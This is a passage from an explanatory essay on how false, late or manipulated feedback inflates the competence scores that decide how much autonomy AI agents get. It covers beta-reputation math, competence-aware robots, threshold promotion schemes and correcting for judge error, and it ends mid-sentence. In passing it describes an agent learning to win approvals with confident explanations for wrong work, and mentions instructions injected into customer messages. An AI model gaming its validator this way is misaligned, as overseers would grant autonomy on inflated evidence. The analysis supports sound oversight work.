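# How false and late feedback distorts learned estimates of an agent's competence

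## How a system learns from outcomes how much to trust an agent

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might pay refunds, edit code, or steer a delivery robot. Someone has to decide how much of this work the agent may do without human supervision, and some systems base that decision on the agent's record. The agent starts under close supervision, the system tracks how often its work turns out well, and the operator reduces supervision once the record is good enough.

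The approach appeals to engineers because they can rarely establish in advance how well an agent will perform in the field, and because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. Its weakness is that the record consists of somebody's verdicts on the work, which can be wrong, late, missing or deliberately false, while the usual calculations treat recorded verdicts as fact.

### The loop

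After the agent takes an action, a validator gives a verdict of success or failure. A validator is any source whose verdict goes into the record: a person, a test suite, a second model acting as judge, or a business record such as a customer complaint. The system uses the verdict to update its competence estimate, which is the probability it currently assigns to the agent doing this kind of task correctly (many papers call it a trust score). A rule converts the estimate into an autonomy level, meaning how much the agent may do without a person's approval or supervision. A move to a higher level is a promotion, and a move to a lower one is a demotion. The level also affects which of the agent's later actions anyone checks.

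That last step makes the process a loop. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop for robots, using a model with four levels of autonomy. At the first level, a person performs the action by hand. At the second, the robot must ask for approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a person stands ready to override it, and at the fourth, it acts with no person involved. The robot can receive approvals and disapprovals only at the second level and overrides only at the third, so it gets no feedback at the fourth.

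In their simulated delivery task, the robot asked for approval on 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, it took 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to manual control. The designers intended this, since their model penalizes human help. But by then the robot was receiving no new approvals, disapprovals or overrides.

In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, the person's job similarly shrinks from applying every change, to reviewing only unverified or contested claims, to auditing samples. A mistaken early verdict can therefore shift the trust estimate and also help remove the later checks that would have exposed the mistake.

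### From verdicts to a number

A widely used way to turn verdicts into an estimate comes from online marketplaces. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes a way to rate traders whom their customers have never met. It uses the beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of an unknown success probability, from 0 to 1. Two counts determine the curve's shape.

The counts start at Beta(1,1), which is a flat line: before any evidence, every success rate is as plausible as every other. Each success adds one to the first count and each failure adds one to the second. After r successes and s failures the curve is Beta(r+1, s+1), and its mean is

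(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The system uses this value, the posterior mean ("posterior" because it comes after the evidence), as its competence estimate. Jøsang and Ismail give an example with seven good outcomes and one bad one, where the estimate is 8/10, or 0.8, compared with a raw success rate of 7/8, or 0.875. The two starting counts pull the estimate towards one half, and their effect shrinks as the record grows.

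An agent with 9 successes in 10 tasks has the same raw success rate as one with 90 in 100, but the posterior means are 10/12, about 0.83, and 91/102, about 0.89. The curves differ more in width. The middle 95% of the first runs from 0.59 to 0.98, and of the second from 0.83 to 0.94. An agent that gets two tasks in five wrong could have produced the short record, but almost certainly not the long one.

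Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, compare a record of 1 success in 2 outcomes with one of 100 in 200. Both have a mean of exactly one half, so the mean alone cannot distinguish them. They therefore store a second number, the certainty, which measures how far the probability curve for the agent's success rate has moved from its flat starting shape. The certainty is 0 with no evidence and 0.25 after one outcome.

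The usual textbook formula for error bars, which assumes a bell curve, is also unreliable on short records. If an agent has 10 successes in 10, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, as though the agent's true success rate were known exactly. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations of language models. Even with 100 data points, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals taken from the beta curve did well.

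Designers often adjust the counts. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, shrink the old counts by a forgetting factor γ before adding each new outcome, so that recent behaviour weighs more, and let each failure add a penalty ω that can be larger than one. They show that for an agent with a constant success rate ρ, the score settles on average at

ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

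With ω = 3, an agent that is right 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75. This is deliberately cautious, but it means the score is no longer a probability of success. An operator who sets a threshold of 0.95 may not realise that it requires an agent to be right about 98.3% of the time. Forgetting also limits how much evidence the system can accumulate. With γ = 0.99 and no extra penalty, the counts never add up to more than 100 outcomes' worth, however long the agent has been at work.

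### A refund agent and its review

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. A decision's true outcome is whether it was correct under the shop's policy, regardless of what anyone later said about it. Each decision has a 90% chance of being correct, independent of the others. The shop doesn't know this figure and is trying to learn it.

While the agent works under supervision, a validator marks each decision as a success or a failure, and the shop runs the plain Beta update, starting from Beta(1,1). After at least 100 outcomes, the shop reviews the agent and promotes it to unsupervised work if the posterior mean is at least 0.95.

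With exactly 100 outcomes, the agent needs at least 96 successes to pass. That gives a mean of 97/102, or 0.951, whereas 95 successes give only 96/102, or 0.941.

Suppose for now that every verdict is correct and arrives at once. An agent that is right 90% of the time will average 90 successes in 100, and it can reach 96 only by luck. The chance of that is the binomial sum

P(at least 96 successes) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100−k), for k from 96 to 100,

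which comes to 0.024. With perfect, immediate feedback, then, the shop wrongly promotes this agent at the review about 2% of the time. That is the baseline from which faulty feedback departs.

The minimum of 100 outcomes makes a lucky pass much less likely. Without it, 18 successes in a row would be enough, since 19/20 is exactly 0.95, and a 90% agent has a 15% chance of starting with 18 straight successes. The 2% chance applies to a single review. If the shop retested the agent on a fresh batch of 100 after each failure, the agent's chance of passing within ten tries would be about 21%.

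Even when every verdict is correct, the rule is less strict than its 0.95 threshold suggests. After 96 successes in 100, the middle 95% of the curve runs from 0.90 to 0.98, so the agent's actual rate of 90% is right at the edge of that range. Starting from the flat line, the probability that the true rate is at least 0.95 is only about 57%. A more careful shop would require the lower end of the interval, rather than the mean, to clear some threshold. More good agents would then fail the review, and an agent that is truly right 97% of the time already has about an 18% chance of failing.

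The rule is a simpler variant of one that Li, Zou and colleagues propose in *SAFEFLOW* (2025). Their rule has the same flat start, a window of the last 100 operations and a threshold such as 0.98, but it counts any operation in which the agent commits no violation as a "success".

After a wrong promotion, the shop gets about 100 bad decisions in every 1,000 requests and nobody checks them, while a wrong refusal wastes staff time. Learning theorists add up such losses as regret, which *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) defines as the loss a learning rule incurs minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For the shop, the fixed choices might be "always ask a person" and "never ask". Under the standard in *Conservative Bandits* (2016), a rule is learning only if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

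### Competence, authority and the feeling of trust

The 0.95 in the shop's rule is a threshold on competence, meaning whether the agent can do the task. A promotion changes the agent's authority, meaning what it has permission to do. An agent can have one without the other. For example, it may judge large refunds well but have no permission to pay them, or judge them badly but hold a working key to the payment system.

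Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define competence as what the agent can infer or plan, and authority as what effects the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf. They argue that more competence does not by itself justify more authority. A good record is evidence that the agent will probably use its authority effectively, but not that it would resist an injected instruction, such as a line hidden in a customer's message telling it to approve everything. In the refund example, the 90% covers only ordinary requests, so it doesn't measure how the agent handles hostile ones.

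*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a design proposal without an implementation, proposes keeping an agent's capability estimates and permissions in separate records. The estimates come from benchmarks and task outcomes, and the permissions come from signed files that the agent cannot alter. A change that reduces the agent's authority can take effect at once, but one that expands it needs the owner's approval.

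The meaning of "competence" varies. Basich and colleagues use it for the level of autonomy that is least costly for the robot and its human supervisor together, so a robot may count as less competent if its supervisor underrates it. In the refund example, competence is the agent's own 90%, whatever the staff think of it.

How much the staff trust it is another separate quantity. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See concluded that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. They also warn that people often fail to rely on automation appropriately. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying this, quantifies a person's trust, starting from questionnaire answers and also tracking whether the person accepts or rejects the system's output. It uses a beta distribution with the same kind of counts, but the distribution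 describes the probability that the person *accepts* the output. A credulous user can push that probability towards 1 without the system getting any better.

People also give agents more autonomy based on feeling alone, without a formula. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent shifted towards approving actions automatically, though they also interrupted more often when something seemed unusual. If a shop counts approvals as successes, and a clerk who has come to like the agent clicks "approve" without reading, the shop records the clerk's trust as evidence of the agent's competence.

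### Four faults in the feedback

The careless click is an example of a false verdict. A false verdict is either a false confirmation, which marks wrong work as a success, or a false rejection, which marks correct work as a failure. More data does not fix either kind if the validator keeps making the same mistake. Basich and colleagues prove that, given enough feedback in every situation, their robot's model converges on the human's true pattern of responses, and they argue that occasional early errors stop mattering as feedback accumulates. This guarantee only covers what the human will say, so if the human consistently approves bad refunds, the model will learn to predict those approvals accurately.

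Verdicts can also be late. The outcome delay is the time between an action and its verdict, and the outcome is pending until the verdict arrives. A refund to a fraudster, for example, may look fine for weeks before anyone notices the fraud. Whoever runs the review has to decide how to treat pending cases. Counting them as successes can bias the estimate, and so can leaving them out.

Jøsang and Ismail noted that people may not bother to give feedback, and that negative feedback is especially hard to elicit. If the customers who stay silent are mostly unhappy ones, then most of the missing feedback is about failures, and the agent's record looks better than its actual performance.

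Finally, someone may manipulate the verdicts to move the estimate. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings, partly by rating each other favourably and partly by making honest sales beforehand. A check for false verdicts would not have flagged the ratings from those sales, because the sales were honest.

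## Systems that set autonomy from validated outcomes

The harm from a false or late verdict depends on how the system uses it. The refund shop compares its count of verdicts with a threshold. The competence-aware system of Basich and colleagues, the robot model with four autonomy levels, uses verdicts to predict how its supervisor will react. A customer-support system from 2026 uses them to train a second model, which filters the first model's actions.

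### The competence-aware system

The robot has to reach a goal through a series of situations, such as a busy crosswalk or a closed door, at the lowest expected cost. That cost includes the supervisor's time. At each step its planner chooses an action and an autonomy level: manual control, approval in advance, supervision, or no supervision.

To compare the levels, the planner needs to predict whether the supervisor will approve, disapprove, override or give no feedback. The system keeps a feedback profile, written λ, which gives the probability of each response for each situation, action and level. The profile starts as a default guess, and the system revises it as responses come in.

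Suppose the robot is in situation s. Let T(s′) be the probability that its own action takes it to situation s′, and τ(s′) the probability that the supervisor would take it there after seizing control. If the robot asks for approval first, it reaches s′ with probability

λ(approval) × T(s′) + λ(disapproval) × [s′ = s],

where the bracket equals 1 if s′ is the situation the robot is already in, and 0 otherwise. (A robot that hears "no" stays where it is.) If it acts under supervision, the probability is

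λ(no feedback) × T(s′) + λ(override) × τ(s′).

With no supervision the probability is just T(s′), and the feedback profile drops out.

The refund shop could plan this way too. Suppose a clerk objects to a share p of the agent's decisions, with these invented times. Reviewing a decision in advance takes the clerk 2 minutes, plus 4 more to redo a rejected one by hand, for an average of 2 + 4p. Watching the agent work takes 1 minute per decision, plus 12 to step in and undo one the clerk objects to, for an average of 1 + 12p. If the clerk objects to exactly the 10% of decisions that are wrong, supervision is faster, at 2.2 minutes against 2.4. If the clerk also objects to correct decisions that make up 6% of the total, p rises to 0.16 and advance approval becomes faster, at 2.64 minutes against 2.92, even though the agent is equally good in both cases.

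This is why Basich and colleagues remark that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". Because they define competence as the lowest-cost level of autonomy, a supervisor's overrating of the robot also counts in its favor. If a clerk objects to only 2 decisions in 100, the cost of supervision falls to 1.24 minutes, even though 10 of those 100 decisions are still wrong.

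Unsupervised work would require nothing from the clerk, so the planner will choose it whenever it is available, unless the designers' model of the task penalizes wrong refunds heavily enough.

### Gated exploration

A second table, the autonomy profile (κ), keeps the planner from going straight to unsupervised work. It lists the autonomy levels that the system may use for each action in each situation. Some of its restrictions can be permanent, such as legal ones, and others are temporary. Basich and colleagues advise designers to start with a strict profile where failure would be serious, for example near pedestrians, and a looser one where testing suggests the risk is low.

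A procedure called gated exploration loosens the temporary restrictions. From time to time, the system considers a level next to its current one, favouring levels with a lower expected cost. If κ already includes the level, the system may try it. Otherwise, it must ask the supervisor, and the level is added to κ only if the supervisor approves. This approval matters much more than approval of a single action because it also covers later occasions of the same kind.

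Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that must use the oncoming lane to pass a parked truck. After a period with very few overrides in daylight and sparse traffic, the car asks its driver for permission to do this unsupervised in those conditions. They also prove that if a system starts with only autonomy levels that its supervisor would allow, gated exploration will never give it one that the supervisor wouldn't, because it can gain a new level only with the supervisor's approval.

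Level-safety means only that the supervisor finds the system's level of autonomy acceptable. If the manager of the refund shop permits unsupervised refunds because the record looks good, the system stays level-safe even while it pays out bad refunds.

The procedure also only adds levels to κ. The planner can return to a lower level if its estimates start to favor that level, but in the 2020 model unsupervised work produces no feedback that could shift them that way. The 2022 version allows an override at the top level if someone is watching.

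### The convergence theorem

The 2020 paper's main theorem is that, under four conditions, the system eventually uses the lowest-cost level of autonomy in every situation, whatever feedback profile it started with.

The supervisor must be nearly consistent, with only a small probability ε of answering the same query differently when there is no new information. Their responses must also come from a stationary distribution, so the probabilities depend on the current situation and don't drift over time. The robot must keep encountering every combination of situation and action. Finally, there must be a path from the initially permitted autonomy levels to the lowest-cost level, through neighbouring levels that the supervisor would be willing to permit.

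In the proof, the feedback profile converges to the supervisor's true response frequencies because the robot keeps encountering every situation and the supervisor's habits don't change. After that, one more signal can't be expected to change which level has the lowest cost. The robot always has some chance of trying a neighbouring level, and the supervisor is willing to permit every level on the path, so the robot eventually reaches the lowest-cost level. The theorem doesn't establish how many signals this takes.

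The theorem's conditions don't require the supervisor's feedback to be accurate, and even accurate feedback can lead to a poor result. For example, a robot might be able to open "push" doors but not "pull" doors, and be unable to tell them apart. Its supervisor correctly approves one kind and rejects the other, but the answers look random to the robot. It still converges, possibly on a low level of autonomy for all doors. A follow-up paper, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020), acknowledges that the theorem doesn't establish how good the learned competence is.

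Their remedy is to have the system look for situations in which it can't predict any signal with confidence, then search its unused sensor data for a feature that separates the approvals from the disapprovals. In one example, a robot gets 50% approvals and 50% disapprovals at closed doors. Once its model includes door size, it finds that it gets approval for every light door and disapproval for every heavy one. This helps when the supervisor has a reason the robot has missed. The method can't show that the reason is good, because it treats any feature that predicts the feedback as an improvement.

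The 2022 paper gives an example of overriding a system for a bad reason. When a self-driving car is correctly waiting for oncoming traffic, its driver may override it because of pressure from the cars queuing behind. Adding the queue to the model would improve its predictions of these false rejections, but the car would still have been right to wait.

The same paper examines overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype. For each driver, the researchers correlated three types of override with eleven features of the situation. One feature had a correlation of 0.29 with one type of override for the first driver and −0.04 for the second. All but two of the 66 correlations were weaker than 0.4. So the drivers reacted to different things, and the chosen features explained little of either driver's behavior. A record that pools several supervisors would mix such habits. *An Introspective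 Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a dissertation from 2023, extends the model to several operators whose condition can change, and reports that the same guarantees hold.

The stationarity condition is also hard to meet. Basich and colleagues accept that a supervisor's responses will change as they watch the robot work, but argue that the responses will settle if the robot's abilities stay fixed. They suggest a training phase for supervisors and a shared standard for feedback. Their argument wouldn't cover an AI agent whose operator regularly swaps in a new underlying model, because that agent's abilities aren't fixed.

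### Results for the delivery robot and the car

Basich and colleagues tested the system in simulation and averaged the results over ten trials. A delivery robot had to cross a campus with crosswalks and doors. It couldn't perceive that some crosswalks had better visibility than others. It could see door colours but wasn't told what they meant, and their meaning differed between buildings. At obstacles, κ initially allowed only manual control and advance approval. The score was the share of situations in which the robot would use the optimal level of autonomy.

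In the first experiment, the robot had the same start and goal every time. By episode 150, after about 275 feedback signals, it scored close to 100% on the situations it could still reach under its current plan. Its score over all situations stayed at about 90% because it had stopped visiting most of them. This violates the "no starvation" condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to the situations the robot stopped visiting.

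In the second experiment the start and goal changed at random, so the robot kept seeing the whole campus. It scored about 95% over all situations by episode 150, and close to 100% by episode 450, after about 375 signals. In a third test, a simulated car that had to pass an obstacle reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 signals, most of them from the first 20 episodes. Its score then levelled off because it had learned to do the whole manoeuvre without supervision and no longer received feedback.

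These signals were few, and collecting them took no extra work because each came from help the robot needed anyway. But the experiments provide little evidence about faulty feedback, because the score compares the robot's choices with the levels that would be optimal *given the simulated supervisor's responses*. If that supervisor had approved dangerous crossings, the approvals would have shifted both the robot's data and the standard for judging it in the same direction, and the robot could still have scored close to 100%.

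### Learning from support operators' clicks

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles real customers inside a company's support software. It opens procedures, fills in forms, writes to customers and closes conversations.

The company introduces the system in stages. First it logs the work of human operators, typically for a week or longer, and trains a language model to predict their next action. The model then becomes a "copilot", which proposes actions for operators to accept or correct. To save time, operators decide only on critical actions, such as sending a message or ending a conversation. The model carries out non-critical steps, such as opening a screen, by itself.

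The clicks from this stage train a second model, the critic, which scores each critical action that the first model proposes from 0 to 1. If the score is at least a threshold τ, the system performs the action. Otherwise, it hands over to an operator. The company sets τ so that operators would accept at least a target share, such as 0.9, of the actions that pass. At first, an operator still reviews the final step of each session, but later the system can finish sessions alone. If warning signs appear for a topic, the system returns to copilot mode for that topic and collects new clicks.

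So the system decides on each critical action separately, unlike the refund shop, which promotes its agent as a whole. This suits an agent with uneven abilities. Operators accepted about 87% of this agent's proposed clicks on interface controls, but only about 51% of its proposed messages.

Borovkov and colleagues describe the critic's score as an estimate of whether an action is correct. But the critic is trained on clicks, so it learns to predict whether an operator would accept the action. To measure the difference, the researchers collected 9,370 rejections from four days and had annotators review samples of them. They estimate that 37.2% of the rejected suggestions were acceptable and 43.2% were errors by the model. An operator might have rejected an acceptable suggestion because they wanted a softer tone, for example, or preferred to make an optional check first. The remaining rejections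 occurred because the model lacked the necessary information or capabilities, or for a mixture of rarer reasons.

False rejections on this scale would greatly affect the refund shop's reviews. Suppose the clerks catch every wrong decision, but 37.2% of the decisions they reject are correct. The agent that is right 90% of the time would then average about 84 recorded successes per 100 decisions. An agent that is right 97% of the time would fail the review about 52% of the time, compared with 18% under perfect feedback.

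The annotators reviewed only rejections, however, so the study has no matching estimate for false confirmations, in which an operator accepted a wrong suggestion. False confirmations are more dangerous than false rejections because they train the critic to approve the same mistake when no operator is checking.

Borovkov and colleagues then ran three comparisons on live traffic, randomly assigning customers to one of two versions of the service. They mainly measured the average time operators spent per customer, counting sessions that needed no operator as zero.

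- Against operators working without the system, it cut this time from 227 to 139 seconds, or 39%. The test lasted a week, with about 15,500 customers in each group.
- Against an older chatbot with scripted steps, it cut the time from 125 to 105 seconds, or 16%, over 32 days with about 77,000 customers in each group.
- Within the new system, dropping the operator's final confirmation cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds. The paper calls this a 25% reduction, but by its own figures it is 20%. (The saving is 25% of the *new* time.)

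Handling time alone doesn't measure correctness, since a session that the system handles wrongly without an operator also counts as zero seconds. The share of sessions that the system completed without an operator, 45%, doesn't measure it either. If the system is waiting for a reply and the customer doesn't write back before a time limit, the session counts as automated, whether the customer was satisfied or gave up.

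The researchers measured correctness separately. Trained evaluators scored a random sample of conversations from 0 to 100 without knowing which version had produced them, and the scores did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in any of the three comparisons. These scores are much better evidence of correctness than operators' clicks, and few designs of this kind have comparable evidence.

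A daily sample of 400 conversations fixes the average score to within about 3 points, and a week of such samples to within about 1. If the system completely ruined one conversation in every hundred and handled the others as well as before, the average would drop by one point, which is within the daily margin of error and about equal to the weekly one. The company used the scores to evaluate the system, but the threshold that sets its autonomy still depends on what operators would accept.

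It isn't entirely clear how much autonomy the tests covered. In the paper's description of the method, the system performs critical actions, including sending messages, whenever the critic approves. But the ethics statement lists sending messages among the actions that require explicit human approval. That requirement is hard to reconcile with 45% of sessions running from start to finish without an operator.

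### Promotion at a threshold

SAFEFLOW, the protocol by Li and colleagues that the refund shop's rule simplifies, promotes agents without a supervisor's permission. Each promotion gives an agent access to more sensitive information. An agent moves up one level when its mean over the last 100 operations exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. If every operation counts equally, an agent with one violation still qualifies, with a mean of 100/102, or about 0.9804, but an agent with two does not.

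Operations involving more sensitive information carry more weight, so an agent earns access to secrets more slowly by handling trivial information. Li and colleagues don't specify the size of the weights, which strongly affects promotion. With a perfect record of total weight W, the mean is (1 + W)/(2 + W), which exceeds 0.98 only if W is more than 48. Even 100 perfect operations therefore won't earn a promotion if their average weight is below 0.48. For a jump of two or more levels, the rule uses a longer record, such as 150 or 200 operations.

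After a single violation, an agent immediately loses access to information as sensitive as what it mishandled. SAFEFLOW therefore withdraws trust faster than the competence-aware system, but only for actions unrelated to the task or output that is illegal, harmful or against policy. A refund agent that misjudges one request in ten in good faith probably commits no such violation, so it could earn a promotion with a score of 0.99. The judge is a large reasoning model, and the protocol simply assigns it a higher trust level than everything it judges.

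Other recent designs combine a threshold with human permission. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), the system tracks how often a professional corrects the agent's work on a given skill. The agent gains autonomy if this correction rate is below a fixed limit, the rate is lower than it was three review windows earlier, and a person authorizes the change. Where a reliable automatic scorer exists, enough of the work must also pass it. The agent loses autonomy automatically when the correction rate gets too high.

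An agent that needs no corrections from the start can never meet the requirement for a falling correction rate, because its rate can't go below zero. The rate can also fall because the reviewer tires. If the refund clerk catches every mistake at first but only half of them three windows later, the correction rate falls from 10% to 5% even though the agent hasn't changed. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend monitoring reviewers as well. Their small pilot used another model to judge the quality of the agent's output and didn't test the promotion rule.

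*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair network faults. The design likewise counts a low rate of human overrides, along with fast repairs, as a reason to promote an agent. It demotes the agent only in the categories of incident where its failure rate gets too high.

The designs differ in what they take to be a success, when they expect to hear about it, and whom they rely on to say so:

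| System | What stands in for the true outcome | When the verdict arrives | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence-aware system (Basich and colleagues) | The supervisor's response, assumed consistent apart from a little noise | At once; the model leaves out delays | One supervisor whose habits don't change |
| Customer support (Borovkov and colleagues) | An operator's click to accept or correct a proposed action | At once, often before anyone can tell whether the customer's problem is solved | Many operators, whose clicks train a shared critic |
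| SAFEFLOW (Li and colleagues) | The absence of a violation | At once; every operation is a success or a failure, with no pending outcomes | A reasoning model with a higher trust level than the agent |
| Digital Apprentice (Weber and Taneja) | The absence of a correction | Within the same review window | The professional who directs the agent, provided they keep checking |

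## How false confirmations inflate the estimate

False confirmations help bad agents get promoted, and a short formula gives the size of this effect. False rejections, like those by the support operators, hold back good agents instead.

### The observed success rate

Let p be the agent's true competence, s the share of correct decisions the validator confirms, and f the share of wrong decisions it confirms. A perfect validator has s = 1 and f = 0.

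The system can record a success in two ways. Either the agent is right and the validator confirms it, which has probability p × s, or the agent is wrong and the validator confirms it anyway, which has probability (1 − p) × f. The observed success rate is the sum:

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose the refund shop's clerk confirms 99% of correct decisions and 60% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 decisions by the agent that is right 90% of the time, 900 are correct, and the clerk confirms 891 of them. The clerk also confirms 60 of the 100 wrong decisions. The shop records 951 successes, so q = 0.951, just above its threshold of 0.95.

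At the review after 100 outcomes, the agent still needs 96 recorded successes. False confirmations raise its chance of getting them from about 2% under perfect feedback to about 45%.

A clerk who misses 60% of the mistakes may not look careless. Their verdict matches the truth on 93.1% of all decisions, because most decisions are correct and they nearly always recognise those. A shop that checked only the clerk's overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. What matters for promotion is f, and with s fixed at 0.99 its effect on the same agent is steep:

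| Share of wrong decisions confirmed (f) | Observed success rate (q) | Chance of promotion at 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.921 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.951 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 96% |

With f at 0.9, even an agent that is right only half the time would have an observed success rate of 0.945 and about a 35% chance of passing.

False rejections lower the observed rate, so a validator can also make an agent look worse than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the two errors cancel. In the notation used here, the observed rate is too high when p is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when p is above it. For the clerk, that point is 0.6/0.61, or about 0.984, so the clerk's feedback overstates the competence of all but nearly perfect agents.

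The clerk also makes agents harder to tell apart. The formula can be rewritten as q = f + (s − f)·p, so any difference in competence is multiplied by s − f, here 0.39. A real improvement of ten percentage points therefore raises the recorded success rate by only 3.9 points. With perfect feedback, an agent that is right 97% of the time passes the review 82% of the time, while the agent that is right 90% of the time passes 2% of the time. With this clerk, they pass 93% and 45% of the time.

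### Why more data doesn't help

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct the inflation, because the estimate converges on q rather than the agent's true competence.

After 1,000 outcomes with 951 recorded successes, the middle 95% of the shop's beta curve runs from about 0.936 to 0.963, and the true value of 0.90 is well below that range. After 10,000 outcomes at the same rate, the range narrows to about 0.947 to 0.955. A cautious shop that looks at the lower end of the range instead of the mean would feel increasingly safe, because the lower end keeps rising.

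If the shop delays its review until 1,000 outcomes, the chance of wrongly promoting the agent rises from 45% to about 54%. At 10,000 outcomes it is about 67%. With perfect feedback, waiting for 1,000 outcomes would have cut the chance to less than one in ten million. The extra data makes a wrong promotion more likely because q is slightly above the threshold. If q were slightly below it, more data would eventually prevent the promotion, but for a reason that has little to do with the agent's actual competence.

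### Correcting the estimate

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

For the refund agent, this is (0.951 − 0.60) / (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.351/0.39 = 0.90 again. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that judge other models' answers.

However, the shop must already know s and f, and it can't learn them from its record of verdicts, because the record gives only q and the equation has three unknowns. An observed rate of 0.951 fits three explanations equally well: a 90% agent with the clerk described above, a 95.1% agent with a perfect clerk, and a 51% agent with a clerk who confirms all correct decisions and 90% of wrong ones. Another million verdicts would give a more precise value of q but wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations. To choose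 between them, someone has to find out the true outcome of at least some decisions, for instance by audit.

Even when s and f are known exactly, the correction makes the estimate noisier, because dividing by s − f increases its spread. At 100 outcomes, the standard error of the observed rate (roughly, how far it typically lands from its long-run value) is about 0.022. Dividing by 0.39 raises the standard error to 0.055, so the corrected estimate of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.79 to the maximum of 1. The shop would need about 340 of this clerk's verdicts to learn as much as it would from 100 perfect ones.

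One way to use the correction is to keep the raw record and raise the threshold. A true competence of 0.95 corresponds to an observed rate of 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.95, or 0.9705, so the agent would need 98 recorded successes in 100. The 90% agent reaches that about 13% of the time, down from 45% but still well above the 2% under perfect feedback. More data does help here, and after 1,000 outcomes the chance of a wrong promotion is below one in a thousand.

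In practice s and f are estimates too. Suppose the shop has n verdicts, and has measured s on m₁ decisions known to be correct and f on m₀ decisions known to be wrong. The variance of the corrected estimate (the square of its standard error), as Lee and colleagues derive it, is approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)².

The last term in the brackets is often the problem, because a good agent makes few mistakes from which to measure f. If the shop checks 100 random decisions by its 90% agent, only about 10 of them will be wrong. That leaves f uncertain by about 0.15 either way, which raises the standard error of the corrected estimate from 0.055 to about 0.072. A mistaken f also shifts the estimate itself. A shop that believed f was 0.5 would estimate the agent's competence at 0.92, and one that believed it was 0.7 would estimate it at 0.87.

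### When the correction fails

If s equals f, the validator confirms right and wrong work equally often. Every agent then has the same observed rate, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires s and f to differ, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that s exceeds f, so that the judge does better than guessing.

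A validator can satisfy both conditions and still be nearly useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the correction on multiple-choice exam questions. Two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions. A larger model, Mistral Large, then read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right answer. The exam has an answer key, so Fiedler could measure s and f on a third of the questions and test the correction on the rest.

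In biology, the judge confirmed 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers and 65.2% of its wrong ones, so s − f was only 0.094. The 95% interval for Gemma's corrected accuracy ran from 0 to 1, which is too wide to guide any decision but accurately reflects the uncertainty.

The worse failure came from borrowing. Measuring s and f separately for each model costs labour, so an evaluator might measure them once and reuse them. For Qwen's biology answers, the judge had s = 0.988 and f = 0.605, almost the same as the refund clerk. Applying those rates to Gemma, whose observed success rate was 0.699, gives

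(0.699 − 0.605) / (0.988 − 0.605) ≈ 0.245.

Gemma's true accuracy was 0.766. The interval around the corrected figure reached only 0.444, well below the true value, while the raw rate was off by less than 0.07. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the borrowed correction made it appear 33 points less accurate.

So s and f describe how a validator performs on a particular agent's work. Some wrong refunds are easier to spot than others, and f is an average over the mistakes the agent makes. If the shop replaces the model its agent runs on, the mistakes will probably change, and the old f may no longer apply even though the same clerk is checking the refunds.

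The mistakes can also change because the agent adapts to the clerk. Suppose the clerk tends to approve decisions that come with a long, assured explanation. An agent that learns from approvals will produce more of these explanations, for wrong decisions as well as right ones. If f rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and competence stays at 0.90, the observed rate climbs from 0.951 to 0.981, and the agent appears to be improving. If the shop corrects with the old f, it gets (0.981 − 0.60)/0.39, or about 0.977, which is still almost eight points above the agent's actual competence.

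*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model revised its essay drafts in response to another model's scores. The scores rose while the quality of the essays stalled or fell.

### Agents that judge their own progress

In their own experiment, Park and Choi measured s and f for three ways of judging an agent's work. The agent repeatedly edited the landing page and signup process of a web app to get more people to sign up. A simulator counted how many artificial users would do so, based on four features of the page: whether it had a clear signup button, its size, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulator, which the researchers confirmed at the start of every run.

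After each edit, an evaluator accepted or rejected the change, and the system undid rejected changes. The researchers compared three evaluators:

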